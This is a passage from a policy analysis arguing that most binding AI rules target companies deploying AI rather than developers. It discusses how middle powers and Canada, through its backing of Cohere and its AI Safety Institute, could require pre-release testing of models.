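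Even binding rules often do not reach the developer. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Four in five of the bodies responsible had mandates that predate the technology, and they mostly oversee companies that use AI rather than build it. Bans cover what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Under most of these rules, the regulator will pursue a bank whose chatbot leaks customer records, but often nobody has to check before release whether a new model can help a stranger break into the bank.

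Governments' choices partly explain the gap. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close their domestic gaps without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. Among the countries in the sample, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers, and neither hosts a frontier developer. Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

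Market size limits this kind of leverage. A company that would accept a testing rule to keep its European customers might respond to the same rule in a much smaller country by leaving, or by launching there last. Several middle powers with the same rule would be harder to ignore. Schwab and colleagues cite Chatham House research that is pessimistic about worldwide coordination before a cross-border AI crisis, but a few governments could adopt the same testing rule without a global agreement.

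### What a domestic champion would add

A government can directly regulate a developer based in its own country. Ottawa could write its own version of the June order, with proper standards, and apply it to Cohere's models without much risk of American retaliation. Cohere would find it harder to leave Canada than a foreign company would, since it has promised to keep its headquarters there.

These powers come from the company's location, so Canada would have them over Cohere without owning any shares. Public money adds to them only if Cohere would have left Canada without it, or if the confidential agreement gives officials rights that no law provides.

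A domestic model is also a fallback if Washington cuts off American ones again. That might make ministers more willing to regulate American developers, since losing their products would do less harm. So far no government with a champion is known to have demanded more testing as a result, and France argued for less regulation in 2023.

Owning shares in a national champion does not give a government access to the models that most worry testers, such as Fable 5 and Kimi K3. To examine those models, a government needs skilled staff, computing power, and a developer that cooperates voluntarily or is required to by law. Canada's AI strategy set aside C$50 million for its AI Safety Institute, while the government committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere, as much as 32 times the institute's funding. The institute could test both Cohere's models and foreign ones, but it would need legal authority to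 delay a release.
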